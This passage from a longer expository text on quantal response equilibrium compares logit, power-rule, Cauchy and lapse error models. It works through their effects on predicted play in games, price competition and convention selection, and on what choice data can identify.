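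Readers of this literature need to check what q refers to. As *q-exponential family for policy optimization* (2024) explains, an entropy with index q leads to a choice rule built from a function called the q-exponential, but with index 2 − q. This function is

exp_q(x) = [1 + (1 − q)x]^(1/(1−q))

and becomes the ordinary exponential at q = 1. An index of 1.5 therefore means a heavy tail if it belongs to the q-exponential and exact zeros if it belongs to the entropy.

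Random errors can produce the same rules. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, consider a shop that sees its profit only at the price it actually posts. The shop can learn how uncertain profit is at each price, but not whether profits at different prices rise and fall together. They assume that players resolve this uncertainty optimistically, by adopting whichever pattern makes the best action look as good as possible on average. The choice rule then depends only on the error distribution of each separate action. Writing F for that distribution,

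pᵢ = 1 − F(μ − uᵢ)

where μ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Exponential errors give logit and uniform errors give sparsemax. If large errors become rarer with the square of their size, so do large mistakes.

All these rules are invariant to added constants, so by the argument of the previous section they violate IIA whenever q differs from 1. Pitis confirms this with a numerical example across the family, in which only Shannon entropy satisfies IIA.

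### Heavy tails from a population of logit players

The rules above give the heavy tail to a single player. Pooling logit players with different precisions can also produce one, as in the earlier example of a careful and a careless half, and the result can even be a power law. Suppose that λ varies across people according to an exponential distribution with mean m. Low values are then the most common, and the density is (1/m)e^(−λ/m). For a person with precision λ, the odds of a mistake that loses Δ are e^(−λΔ). Averaging over the population gives

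∫₀^∞ e^(−λΔ) (1/m) e^(−λ/m) dλ = (1/m) / (Δ + 1/m) = 1/(1 + mΔ)

A person's error rate is slightly lower than the odds, because it equals e^(−λΔ)/(1 + e^(−λΔ)). The denominator lies between 1 and 2, so the error rate lies between half of e^(−λΔ) and all of it. The same must hold for the averages:

1/(2(1 + mΔ)) ≤ average error rate ≤ 1/(1 + mΔ)

Both bounds fall in proportion to 1/Δ at large losses, so the population's mistake rate has a power-law tail. The exact rate approaches 0.69/(mΔ), where 0.69 is ln 2. Matching the table at a loss of 1 requires m = 1.33. The mistake rate is then 8.8% at a loss of 5 and 4.8% at a loss of 10, both higher than with Cauchy errors.

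Nearly all of the large mistakes come from a minority. About 14% of this population have a λ below 0.2, and they make about 84% of the mistakes that lose 10. The shape of the tail therefore depends on how many people have a λ close to zero, and hardly at all on how careful the others are. The exponential distribution puts many people there. A gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter a and a scale θ, can put fewer there, and with it the average of e^(−λΔ) is

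(1 + θΔ)^(−a)

With a = 2, the tail falls as the inverse square of the loss, like the Tsallis rule with q = 1/2. The two rules are related because (1 + θΔ)^(−a) is exactly a q-exponential, with index 1 + 1/a. The stretched exponential with c below 1 is also an average of ordinary exponentials with different rates. An analyst who sees only pooled choices may therefore be unable to tell whether people have an unusual cost of precision or have ordinary costs that differ from person to person. The same averaging applies to one person whose λ varies from day to day.

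Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, generalises the rational inattention model by replacing its Shannon cost of information with a family of costs indexed by a parameter α. At α = −1 the cost is Shannon's, and errors fall exponentially as the reward for a correct choice grows. Above −1 they fall more slowly, as the reward to the power −2/(1 + α), and below −1 they vanish once the reward is large enough.

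Ui fitted the model to an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which people guessed which of two equally likely states was true, for rewards of between 5 and 95 probability points. Assuming everyone had the same cost of information gave an α of about 24. Allowing the level of the cost, but not α, to differ between people reduced the estimate to 3.18. At large rewards, doubling the reward would cut errors by about 5% according to the first estimate and by about 28% according to the second.

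This is because some people were already accurate at the lowest reward and others remained inaccurate at the highest. Neither group's accuracy changed much with the reward, so the pooled data looked flat, and a model that gave everyone the same cost could fit them only with a very heavy tail. Still, an α of 3.18 is far from the Shannon value of −1, so differences between people in the level of the cost explain much of the apparent heaviness but not all of it. Ui's model leaves out lapses and variation within a person, either of which could explain some of the rest.

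### What a single λ gets wrong

A representative agent summarises a mixed population as one fictional player whose choice probabilities equal the population's average in every game. Golman proves that the representative agent of logit players with different precisions is not a logit player. Some independent, identically distributed errors do reproduce the average when players have two actions, but no such errors exist when they have four or more.

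The reason is easiest to see with four actions. If the errors are independent, knowing the difference between the errors on actions 1 and 2 doesn't help predict the difference between those on actions 3 and 4. In a mixed population, a large difference in one pair suggests that the person has a low λ, which makes a large difference in the other pair more likely. Golman therefore advises analysts who fit pooled data to allow errors to depend on each other across actions. In the examples with three actions, independent errors usually also fail to reproduce a mixed population's choices, but the proof doesn't rule out exceptions.

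Golman's main existence theorem doesn't cover the exponential distribution of λ, because it requires the averaged error differences to have a finite mean. Golman also proposes a weaker condition meant to cover every population, but it requires the tail to fall faster than 1/Δ, and this tail falls only as fast as 1/Δ. The average choice curve still exists, as the calculation above shows. It also keeps the basic properties that members of the population share, such as choosing better actions more often than worse ones, so a mixed population still makes predictions that data could contradict.

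Most applied work instead fits one λ to everybody. The fitted value is then lower than the population's average λ because the error rate is a convex function of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 prevents many more mistakes than raising it from 3 to 4, so people with a low λ add more mistakes to the pooled total than people with a high λ remove. This bias disappears when the payoff gap is very small. Golman shows that the fitted λ approaches that of the least precise person in the population when the gap is very large.

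Golman illustrates the problem with a game that Guyer and Rapoport ran with 214 subjects. One action paid 1 more than the other whatever the opponent did, and the subjects chose it 90% of the time. A λ of 2.20 for everyone would produce that rate, but so would a λ of 1.52 for half the subjects and 3.85 for the other half, which average 2.69. If the worse action paid 5 less instead of 1 less, the mixed population would choose it about fifteen times as often as the uniform one.

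The estimate can be wrong in the other direction when an analyst applies it to a game with smaller stakes. Golman constructs a population in which half the people are almost perfectly rational. This population also fits the 90% figure, so its λ also appears to be 2.20. If the same people played the game with all payoffs divided by 100, the fitted λ would be about 108.

With more than two actions, usually no single λ reproduces the pooled choices, so Golman ran 8,013 simulations and estimated the best-fitting λ in each. This estimate was below the true average λ in 93% of the simulations, and its mean was 85% of the true average. The exceptions occur because changing λ also changes the equilibrium, and therefore the payoffs players face.

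### The power rule

Logit and the power rule are the two specifications that researchers use most often in QRE, according to *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*. The power rule sets the probability of an action in proportion to its expected payoff raised to a power:

P(i) = uᵢ^λ / Σⱼ uⱼ^λ

Luce's ratio rule is the power rule with λ = 1. Under both rules, payoffs must be positive, and adding a constant to all of them changes the prediction. López-Acevedo (1997), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Posted Offer-Markets*, uses the power rule for sellers who post prices because it often leads to closed-form solutions.

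López-Acevedo derives the rule from errors that multiply payoffs instead of being added to them. The player chooses the action with the highest uᵢκᵢ, where κᵢ is a random multiplier with

P(κ ≤ x) = exp(−x^(−λ))

The logarithm of the product uᵢκᵢ is log uᵢ + log κᵢ. The logarithm of the multiplier κᵢ has the Gumbel distribution that produces logit, so the player follows the logit rule with log uᵢ in place of uᵢ. The probability of choosing option i is therefore proportional to exp(λ log uᵢ) = uᵢ^λ.

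The multiplier has a heavy tail, since the probability that it exceeds x falls only as x^(−λ). It is therefore tempting to conclude that the power rule makes large mistakes more common than logit does. It does the opposite. Write the payoff of the worse action as the best payoff minus Δ. The odds of choosing it against the best action are

(1 − Δ/best)^λ

These odds never exceed exp(−λΔ/best), because 1 − x is at most e^(−x) for any x between 0 and 1. This bound is the logit rule that matches the power rule for very small losses. If the best payoff is 20 and the two rules match at a loss of 1 instead, the power rule predicts about half as many mistakes as logit at a loss of 5, and about a thirtieth as many at a loss of 10. At a loss of 20, the worse action pays nothing, and the power rule predicts that the player never chooses it.

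The heavy tail still applies, but to the ratio of payoffs rather than their difference. To choose an action with a tenth of the best action's payoff, the player must draw a multiplier for it that is at least ten times the best action's multiplier. As the worse action's payoff shrinks towards zero, the required ratio of multipliers grows without limit, even though the payoff loss can never exceed the best payoff.

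The result reverses if the numbers are costs. Researchers who study how drivers choose routes use a power rule called weibit, which *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) presents as the multiplicative counterpart of logit. In its basic form, the probability of a route is proportional to its travel cost raised to a negative power. (*Stochastic User Equilibrium Model with a Bounded Perceived Travel Time* (2024) gives a version that first subtracts a constant from the travel cost.) If a route costs Δ more than the cheapest one, the odds of choosing it are

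(1 + Δ/cheapest)^(−λ)

This is a power law in the loss, and it always lies above the matching exponential. Suppose the fastest route takes 20 minutes and drivers choose a route that is one minute slower 26.9% of the time. Weibit then predicts that they choose one that is ten minutes slower 0.025% of the time, over five times the logit figure. The same formula gives a thin tail when applied to positive payoffs, because they can only fall to zero, whereas costs can grow without limit.

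The power rule does change how play in games responds to the size of the stakes. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change their ratios, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities. With λ = 1.44, a player who chooses between 2 and 1 makes a mistake 27% of the time, and so does a player who chooses between 20 and 10, although the loss is ten times as large. As with contextual logit, an analyst who pooled these two games might infer a very heavy tail. To avoid this, an experimenter can hold the best payoff fixed and lower only the payoff of the worse action. Under the power rule, mistakes then become rarer even faster than logit predicts.

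## How the choice rule changes predicted play

Choice rules that assign similar probabilities to small mistakes can differ tenfold in the probability they assign to a mistake that loses 5. In a game, that mistake may also hurt another player. Suppose Ann can take 1 for sure or gamble on her partner Bob. If she gambles, she gets 2 if Bob chooses correctly but loses 100 if he makes a mistake. Bob loses 5 if he makes the mistake, whatever Ann does.

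If Bob follows the logit rule with λ = 1, he errs 0.67% of the time, and the gamble is worth

0.9933 × 2 − 0.0067 × 100 ≈ 1.3

so Ann should gamble. With the Cauchy errors of the previous section he errs 7.1% of the time, the gamble is worth about −5.2, and Ann should take the sure 1. Under both rules Bob makes a mistake that loses him 1 about 26.9% of the time, so watching him make small mistakes wouldn't help her decide.

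Ann breaks even on the gamble when Bob errs once in 102 choices. Adding a 1% lapse rate to the logit rule makes him err about 1.2% of the time, which is enough to change her best response. If Ann also chooses noisily, by the same rule as Bob, she gambles 58% of the time in the logit equilibrium and 6% of the time in the Cauchy equilibrium.

The choice of rule changes Ann's best response only when her break-even rate lies between the two predicted error rates. If Bob's mistake lost her less than about 12, she should gamble under both rules, and if it lost her more than about 147, she should refuse under both.

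### Predictions that hold for many rules

In some games, equilibrium keeps the losses small. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) discusses a version of matching pennies in which Ann gets 4 if both players pick heads and 1 if both pick tails, while Bob gets 1 if they pick differently. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann picks heads half the time and Bob picks heads a fifth of the time.

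With logit errors at λ = 1, Ann picks heads 72.2% of the time in equilibrium and Bob 39.1%. With the matching Cauchy errors, Ann picks heads 71.7% of the time and Bob 38.3%. The predictions stay close when all the payoffs are multiplied by 10. Ann then picks heads 56.8% of the time under logit and 57.5% under Cauchy errors, and Bob picks heads 20.5% of the time under both. The heavier tails still have little effect because if either player's mistakes led to large losses, that player would make fewer of them, and the other player would adjust until the losses were small again.

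Friedman and Mauersberger work out what a class of choice rules can predict. They assume that players choose better actions more often, and that raising an action's payoff makes players more likely to choose it. They also assume that all players share one rule, which depends only on payoff differences and not on the actions' names. Logit, probit, Cauchy errors and logit with lapses satisfy all these assumptions, but the power rule doesn't.

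In a game with two actions per player, some rule in this class can explain a set of choice frequencies if and only if each player chooses the better action more than half the time and players with more to lose from a mistake make it less often. These conditions are enough because each player supplies one point on the shared choice curve, and one can always draw a suitable curve through points that are in the right order.

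Let p be the probability that Ann picks heads and q the probability that Bob does. Ann loses 5q − 1 by picking tails instead of heads, and Bob loses 2p − 1 by picking heads instead of tails. The first condition alone requires p to be at least 1/2 and q to be between 1/5 and 1/2, which leaves 15% of all possible combinations of p and q. Adding the second condition reduces this to 8%. Across 16 matching pennies games from two published experiments, the corresponding averages are 18.3% and 7.6%. Friedman and Mauersberger prove that the symmetric equilibria take up at most 62.5% of the combinations in any game with two players and two actions each.

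The bounds can even force different rules to make exactly the same prediction. When play is close to random, Ann has more to lose than Bob and so errs less often. Near the Nash equilibrium it is the other way round. As the noise falls and play moves from one to the other, the two error rates must be equal at some point, and then the losses must be equal too:

p = 1 − q and 5q − 1 = 2p − 1

The only solution is p = 5/7 and q = 2/7. Logit predicts this point at λ = 2.14, and Cauchy errors predict it at a width of about 0.54. If people played with those frequencies, the two rules could not be distinguished with any amount of data from this game. In one of the experimental games, Friedman and Mauersberger found play close to such a point, where logit, probit, a mixture of logits and a model with self-chosen precision all fit about equally well. They recommend caution in designing experiments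 to distinguish between such models.

The same approach distinguishes failures caused by the tail from other failures. For each of the 16 games, Friedman and Mauersberger tested the logit equilibrium and the symmetric equilibrium closest to the data. They rejected the logit equilibrium in 11 games and the symmetric one in six. In those six, changing the tail cannot make the model fit as long as both players share a rule based on payoff differences. In the other five games where logit was rejected, a different rule might fit, although choosing a rule separately for each game makes a good fit easier to get. In all four games from one experiment, the second player's choices were less noisy than the first's. Friedman and Mauersberger suspect this is because the payoffs made the better action obvious to the second player.

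Some qualitative predictions also hold throughout the class. In one of their examples, several people each decide whether to pay for something that benefits everyone, and a single contribution is enough. In any symmetric equilibrium, whatever the tail, people with high costs contribute no more often than people with low costs. They can contribute more often in equilibria where players follow different rules.

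Compte gives another reason why the exact form of the errors may not matter. In this model, players become more precise with experience until any further increase would make play unstable. Compte then adds trembles, which sometimes make a player take an action close to the intended one. The trembles typically raise the precision at which play becomes unstable, and as long as they are moderate, the frequencies of the actions hardly change. But because these trembles lead to nearby actions, the result does little to address Ann's worry about one disastrous action.

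### Price competition

Rules based on payoff differences and rules based on payoff ratios can give opposite predictions about which player errs more often. Suppose Ann's two actions are worth 3 and 1, while Bob's are worth 5 and 2. Bob loses 3 by choosing his worse action and Ann loses only 2, so a rule based on differences predicts that Bob errs less often. The power rule, which is based on ratios, predicts that Ann errs less often, because her better action is worth three times as much as her worse one and Bob's only two and a half times as much.

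This distinction can reverse a basic prediction about markets. In Bertrand competition, several sellers post prices for the same product, and the buyer chooses the lowest. If production costs nothing and the buyer pays at most 100, a seller who posts price x expects to earn x times the probability that every rival posts a higher price. In the Nash equilibrium, all sellers post a price of zero, however many there are.

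*The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions* shows that adding sellers lowers the average posted price under the power rule but can raise it under logit. In simulations with λ = 0.15 from an earlier version of the result (Wu, 2013, *Essays on Pricing and Learning in Bertrand Markets*), going from two sellers to five lowers the average price from 49.2 to 33.6 under the power rule and raises it from 37.8 to 42.5 under logit.

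You can see the reason even when rivals post prices completely at random, as they do at the start of Wu's simulations. The table shows how tempting a price of 90 is in that case.

| | Two sellers | Five sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | 50 | 20 |
| Expected profit at the best price | 25 | 8.2 |
| Expected profit at 90 | 9 | 0.009 |
| Loss from posting 90 | 16 | 8.2 |
| Odds of 90 against the best price, logit | 0.09 | 0.29 |
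| Odds of 90 against the best price, power rule | 0.86 | 0.36 |

With five sellers, a price of 90 almost never wins. But the best price also earns much less than before, so a seller loses less by posting 90 instead, and a logit seller posts it more readily. The power rule depends only on the ratio of the two prices' earnings. The best price now earns about 900 times as much as 90, up from less than three times as much, so a seller following the power rule posts 90 less readily.

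Very low prices also become less costly mistakes. Wu finds that in the logit equilibrium, adding sellers moves probability from the middle of the price range to both ends, and the increase at the high end drives the average up. For the power rule, Wu uses a formula that Baye and Morgan derived for the probability that a seller posts a price of x or less:

1 − [1 − (x/100)^(1+λ)]^(1/(1−(n−1)λ))

Here n is the number of sellers, and λ must be less than 1/(n − 1). With λ = 0.15, the probability of posting less than 50 rises from 51% with two sellers to 78% with five.

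Prices also rise under Cauchy errors and lapses, so logit's thin tail is not the cause. Suppose sellers choose among whole-number prices and each price always has some chance of being posted. With enough sellers, someone almost always undercuts any given price, so every price earns close to nothing. Any continuous rule based on payoff differences then gives all prices nearly equal probability, and the average posted price approaches 50. Buyers still benefit from competition in this limit because they pay the lowest price, not the average. If n sellers spread their prices evenly between 0 and 100, the lowest price averages 100/(n + 1).

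The choice rule can also affect whether prices converge. Wu simulated sellers who respond each period to the previous period's prices. With λ = 0.4, prices under the power rule converged with two or three sellers and cycled with four or more. Under logit, they cycled with two, three or four sellers and converged with five or more.

Wu also fitted a learning model to a two-seller experiment and found that the power rule fitted better than logit. This supports the power rule in that market, but the experiment cannot show what happens when more sellers enter.

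### Which convention lasts

Rare mistakes matter most in models where they occasionally move a whole population from one convention to another. In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, studied populations whose members best respond to current play except for occasional lapses. Blume studied the same question with logit errors. As errors become very rare, the population usually spends almost all its time at one convention, and the models predict which one.

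Players leave a convention only after a chain of mistakes. With lapses, every mistake is equally unlikely, so the difficulty of leaving depends on the number of mistakes needed. With logit errors, the odds of a mistake that loses Δ are exp(−λΔ). Multiplying these odds along the chain adds the losses in the exponent, so the difficulty depends on the total payoff lost.

When people meet at random to play a coordination game with two actions, both methods favour the same convention. With three actions, the methods can disagree. For example, suppose 100 landowners and 100 tenants meet in random pairs, and each person names one of three contracts. If both name the same contract, they receive the payoffs below. Otherwise they get nothing.

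| Contract | Landowner gets | Tenant gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose everyone uses contract 1. Tenants will switch to contract 3 once more than 3/13 of the landowners name it, because at 3/13 the two contracts give tenants the same expected payoff (10 × 3/13 = 3 × 10/13). So 24 landowners have to name it by mistake, and each loses 40. The other landowners then follow the tenants, and the whole population has moved to contract 3. The next table gives the fewest mistakes needed for each move, and then the smallest total payoff loss.

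| Move | Fewest mistakes | Smallest total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 38 | 201 |
| 1 to 3 | 24 | 294 |
| 2 to 1 | 34 | 170 |
| 2 to 3 | 34 | 480 |
| 3 to 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 to 2 | 5 | 50 |

If only contracts 1 and 2 existed, contract 1 would be selected by either measure, because leaving it takes 38 mistakes or a loss of 201, compared with 34 mistakes or a loss of 170 for contract 2.

Adding contract 3 changes the result for lapses. The population can now get from contract 1 to contract 2 with 29 mistakes, 24 to reach contract 3 and five more to reach contract 2. Leaving contract 2 still takes 34, so it is harder to leave than to reach from anywhere else, and the population ends up spending almost all its time there.

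With logit errors, the shortcut no longer helps because the 24 landowners would lose 40 each, or 960 in total. The smallest total loss that moves the population out of contract 1 is 201, when 67 tenants name contract 2 and lose 3 each. Moving back from contract 2 takes a total loss of only 170, so the population settles on contract 1. The landowners' large losses help keep the population on the contract that suits them, but only if people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more.

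A rule with a heavier tail than logit can predict a different outcome from lapses. Under a stretched exponential with c = 1/2, each mistake is weighted by the square root of its loss. The difficulty of leaving contract 1 is then 67 × √3, or about 116, and the difficulty of getting back from contract 2 is 34 × √5, or about 76, so the rule still predicts contract 1.

Cauchy errors do lead to contract 2. At large losses, their error rate is proportional to the width of the distribution divided by the loss. As the width shrinks, all mistakes become rarer in the same proportion, so a mistake that loses 40 stays about one-thirteenth as common as one that loses 3. That fixed factor becomes negligible next to the difference in likelihood between 29 and 34 mistakes. The same is true of any power-law tail whose width shrinks in this way, because mistakes with larger losses don't become infinitely rarer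 than those with smaller losses.

Hwang and Newton (2014), in *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin*, study this kind of contract game more generally. They compare uniform errors, which are the lapses used here, with logit errors, and vary whether people err only towards contracts that favour themselves. Three of the four combinations each lead to a different well-known bargaining solution, and the fourth leads to a new one. In theory, then, the error rule can determine how a society divides its gains.

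The theory, however, describes behavior over extremely long periods. If each landowner had a 1% chance of mistakenly naming contract 3, the chance that at least 24 out of 100 would do so at once would be less than one in 10²⁵. A large population that meets at random could keep the "wrong" convention for longer than anyone could observe. The long-run prediction is therefore much harder to test than the assumption behind it, which laboratory experiments can check by measuring how coordination errors change with the payoff lost.

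### Playing against someone who makes mistakes

A player who knows the opponent's choice rule can try to exploit it. In a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, a mistake that loses Bob Δ gives Ann an extra Δ. Mistakes of that size are therefore worth this much to her on average:

Δ × P(mistake at loss Δ)

Under logit with λ = 1, Bob's expected loss is 0.27 when a mistake loses him 1, peaks at 0.28 when it loses him 1.28, and falls to 0.0005 when it loses him 10. Ann therefore does best by keeping the loss from each mistake small, so that Bob makes many of them. With Cauchy errors, his expected loss keeps rising with the size of the loss, towards a limit of 0.36. With lapses, it eventually rises without limit, because Bob keeps making mistakes at the same rate however large the loss.

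These differences can reverse Ann's best strategy. Suppose she must commit to either Firm or Soft before Bob chooses. Under Firm, she loses 2 if he chooses correctly and wins 8 if he makes a mistake. Under Soft, she loses 2.1 if he chooses correctly and 1.1 if he makes a mistake. Soft is worse for Ann whatever Bob does.

Against a logit opponent, Firm is worth −2.00 to her and Soft is worth −1.83. She should commit to Soft, because Bob's mistake then loses him only 1 instead of 10, so he makes it 27% of the time. Against Cauchy errors, Firm is worth −1.64 and Soft is still worth −1.83, so she should commit to Firm. She should also commit to Firm against a logit opponent with a 5% lapse rate, where Firm is worth −1.75.

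Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, show that the best commitment against a noisy opponent can use an action that is always worse than another. They also show that committing can differ from finding an equilibrium in which one player best responds and the other is noisy, although the two approaches are equivalent in zero-sum games when both players are perfectly rational. Against a logit opponent, the best responder's strategy in this equilibrium can earn less than the Nash strategy.

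Milec and colleagues prove some of their results for any rule that gives each action a weight that increases with its payoff and then divides by the sum of the weights. Every such rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the class includes the power rule but not Cauchy errors or lapses. They show that every rule in the class fails a condition that would have guaranteed that a standard learning algorithm finds the best commitment. The condition holds in one-shot zero-sum games if the opponent's probabilities depend only on how the actions rank, for instance 50% for the best and 30% for the second best.

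Changing the tail doesn't make the computation easy. In games with several moves and hidden information, finding the best commitment is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. When the game isn't zero-sum, the proof assumes only that the opponent chooses higher-paying actions more often. For zero-sum games, Milec and colleagues prove NP-hardness for logit opponents.

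In Goofspiel, a card game whose seven-card version has almost 100 million possible histories, an approximate method earned 2.41 more against a logit opponent than perfect play guarantees, while an approximate Nash strategy earned 1.19 more. But a perfect opponent could take 3.85 from the first strategy and only 0.12 from the second. All the noisy opponents followed the logit rule, so the results don't show how much of the gain would remain against people whose large mistakes follow a different pattern.

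The same concern arises in security, where a defender must protect targets from human attackers. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Monotonic Maximin* that most methods optimise against one specific model of the attacker and guarantee nothing if that model is wrong. They propose planning for the worst case among all attackers who choose better options more often than worse ones. This removes the need to know the tail, but it can be very cautious. For Ann's original gamble, the worst such partner errs almost half the time, which makes the gamble worth about −49. She would take the sure 1 even if Bob were a logit player who errs only once in 150 choices.

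## What choices alone can reveal about the error distribution

Planning for the worst possible partner lowers Ann's payoff, so she would rather learn Bob's choice rule from his past play. Haile and colleagues proved that she must restrict the error distribution before she can learn anything from how well a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) fits his choices in a game.

### A model that can fit anything

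Suppose Bob chooses between an action that pays 2 and one that pays 1, and takes the worse one 90% of the time. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) shows that noisy best response can produce this behavior even when the errors average zero. Suppose Bob sees the better action's payoff without error, but his error for the worse action is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The average error is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0, but 90% of the time the worse action seems to pay 3, so he takes it. An error of +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise would produce any other frequency p.

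These errors are independent but have different distributions. Requiring the same distribution for both actions doesn't help if the errors can be correlated. Picture a dial that is 20 units around, with a pointer that stops at a random place. The error on the better action is the pointer's position, and the error on the worse action is the position 2 units further on. Both errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20, yet the worse action's error is 2 higher in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, its position has passed the top of the dial and started again from zero. (Subtracting 10 from both errors makes them average zero.)

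Haile and colleagues prove that in every game with finitely many players and actions, any choice frequencies in which each player uses every action at least occasionally are a QRE for some error distributions with mean zero. This holds even if each player's errors must be independent across actions, or if they must all share one distribution, but it fails if they must satisfy both conditions.

With three actions, we can get frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20% by making the errors on each action much larger than those on the next. Bob takes the first action whenever its error is positive, which happens half the time. Otherwise he takes the second if its error is positive, which happens with probability 0.6, and the third if it isn't. The errors are so much larger than the payoffs that the payoffs no longer matter.

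Requiring equilibrium adds no further restriction. The analyst computes each player's expected payoffs from how often the others actually chose each action, then picks an error distribution that reproduces the player's own choice frequencies. Once this works for every player, their beliefs about one another are correct by construction.

A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for logit. Logit has only one free parameter, so it can fail to fit a single game, but it often fits too easily. If people choose between two actions and take the better one more than half the time, some λ reproduces the frequency exactly, and so does some width of Cauchy errors. Haile and colleagues give a less obvious example, a game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey studied. One action is so bad against a noisy opponent that logit players almost never use it unless λ is small. Varying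 λ lets the logit equilibrium divide the remaining probability between the other two actions in almost any way that favours the Nash action. Much weaker assumptions than logit lead to the same prediction.

### Holding the errors fixed across games

To learn more, an analyst has to compare games and assume that the errors have the same distribution in all of them. Haile and colleagues call this invariance. It makes each game add a point to the same choice curve, whereas otherwise the analyst could pick a new curve for every game. The assumption could easily be wrong, since people may make larger errors when the payoffs are larger.

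Haile and colleagues also describe a test that needs a weaker assumption, because it removes actions instead of changing payoffs. Suppose that when Bob has only two options, he chooses C over A 80% of the time and C over B 70% of the time. When he has all three, he can choose A at most 20% of the time and B at most 30%, so he must choose C at least half the time. This bound holds for any error distribution, even if the errors are correlated, and for a population that mixes careful and careless people. If the data violate it, neither heavier-tailed errors nor pooling different people can explain the violation.

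In a game, however, removing one of Bob's actions may change how Ann plays, and therefore the payoffs of his other actions. To avoid this, an experimenter can use a game in which Ann's payoffs don't depend on what Bob does. The experimenter can also let Bob move first, since Ann's response to each of his remaining actions should then stay the same.

### Regular QRE

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early version of the theorem by restricting the choice rule directly. A regular QRE keeps two conditions that Friedman and Mauersberger also impose: players choose better actions more often (monotonicity), and raising an action's payoff makes players choose it more often (responsiveness). (The other conditions are that every action has some probability and that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.)

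As in the earlier matching pennies game, these conditions rule out most outcomes. If the winner normally gets 1 and the loser −1, but Ann gets 9 when both players choose heads, then in a regular QRE Ann chooses heads at least half the time and Bob between a sixth and half of the time. These ranges cover only a sixth of all possible combinations of their choice frequencies. Raising Ann's prize also makes her choose heads more often, whereas in the Nash equilibrium she always chooses it half the time. Goeree and colleagues cite several experiments in which players in Ann's position responded to the prize in this way.

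The same generality prevents this game from revealing anything about tails. Suppose Ann chooses heads 70% of the time and Bob 30%. Heads then pays Ann 1.6 more than tails, and tails pays Bob 0.8 more than heads. If the two players can differ in how noisy they are, all of the following fit perfectly:

| Error distribution | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, precision | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Probit, standard deviation | 3.05 | 1.53 |
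| Cauchy, width | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Goeree and colleagues show that any independent, identically distributed errors can reach every point inside the permitted region in this way.

Goeree and colleagues also give an example of how monotonicity can fail. Three options pay 1, 2 and 3 and have independent normal errors, with a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. With these values, the player chooses the worst option about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Someone who assumed that the errors had equal variance would conclude that large mistakes are more common than small ones, although normal errors have thin tails. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this, but the example is a reason to check whether large mistakes are concentrated on particular actions.

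### Cyclic monotonicity

In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum jointly test all error distributions that stay the same from game to game. Their test relies on the fact that a player who adds such errors to payoffs behaves as if maximising expected payoff minus a cost of precision. The cost depends on the error distribution, and for logit it is given by Shannon entropy. Because the cost function is the same in every game, the player can't do better in one game by using the probabilities from another.

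Write pⱼᵐ for the frequency of action j in game m and uⱼᵐ for its expected payoff. Now go through a series of games that ends where it began, and for each game write down that the player wouldn't gain by using the previous game's probabilities. When we add up these inequalities, every cost appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

Σₘ Σⱼ (uⱼᵐ⁺¹ − uⱼᵐ) pⱼᵐ ≤ 0

This is cyclic monotonicity. For two games, with primes marking the second, it becomes

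Σⱼ (uⱼ′ − uⱼ)(pⱼ′ − pⱼ) ≥ 0

so play must on average shift towards the actions whose payoffs rose the most. With only two actions, it just means that people choose an action more often when its advantage grows.

Melo and colleagues had 96 students play four versions of matching pennies with three cards instead of two sides of a coin. The games differed only in the row player's payoffs. The pooled choices violated the inequalities by far more than chance would explain, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from the row players. Allowing for different degrees of risk aversion didn't change the pooled result.

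Between the third game and the fourth, the expected payoff of the row player's first action fell by 2.5 points, but its published frequency rose from 34% to 47%. The second action's payoff fell by only 0.3 points, and its frequency fell from 46% to 22%. In the fourth game, the second action was the best of the three, but the row players chose it least. The two-game sum is −0.39. Under any invariant error distribution, whatever its shape, this sum must be at least zero, so changing the tail cannot fix the misfit.

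When Melo and colleagues tested the students one at a time, they rejected the hypothesis for only 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. They take this as a sign that people differ. But differences in precision alone can't explain the pooled rejection. If the same people play every game, and each of them satisfies the inequalities when facing the same expected payoffs, then their average does too. In this experiment, different sessions played different sets of games, so the mix of people changed from game to game. Students may also have had different beliefs about their opponents.

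A simpler explanation is that the individual tests had little data. On average, a student's choices violated 42% of the inequalities, but each student played only 10 or 20 rounds of a game. Melo and colleagues showed that their test detects violations using simulations with at least 250 rounds per game. The individual results are therefore weak evidence that most people follow a noisy choice rule. They can't show which rule, because logit, Cauchy errors and lapses all satisfy the inequalities.

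### Predicting sets of outcomes

Another response is to predict a set of possible outcomes instead of exact frequencies, as *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2021) does. Players in its model choose better actions more often, as in regular QRE, but their beliefs about others needn't be correct as long as they rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. The resulting sets contain every regular QRE, so an analyst can reject all regular QRE at once without specifying an error distribution.

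The sets of choices that M equilibrium allows can be very large, as Goeree and García-Pola (2023) point out in *S Equilibrium*. If one action pays $10 and the other pays $0, regardless of what the opponent does, M equilibrium allows people to choose the worthless action 49% of the time. The model uses only the order of the payoffs, so it doesn't predict how much rarer a mistake becomes as the loss grows.

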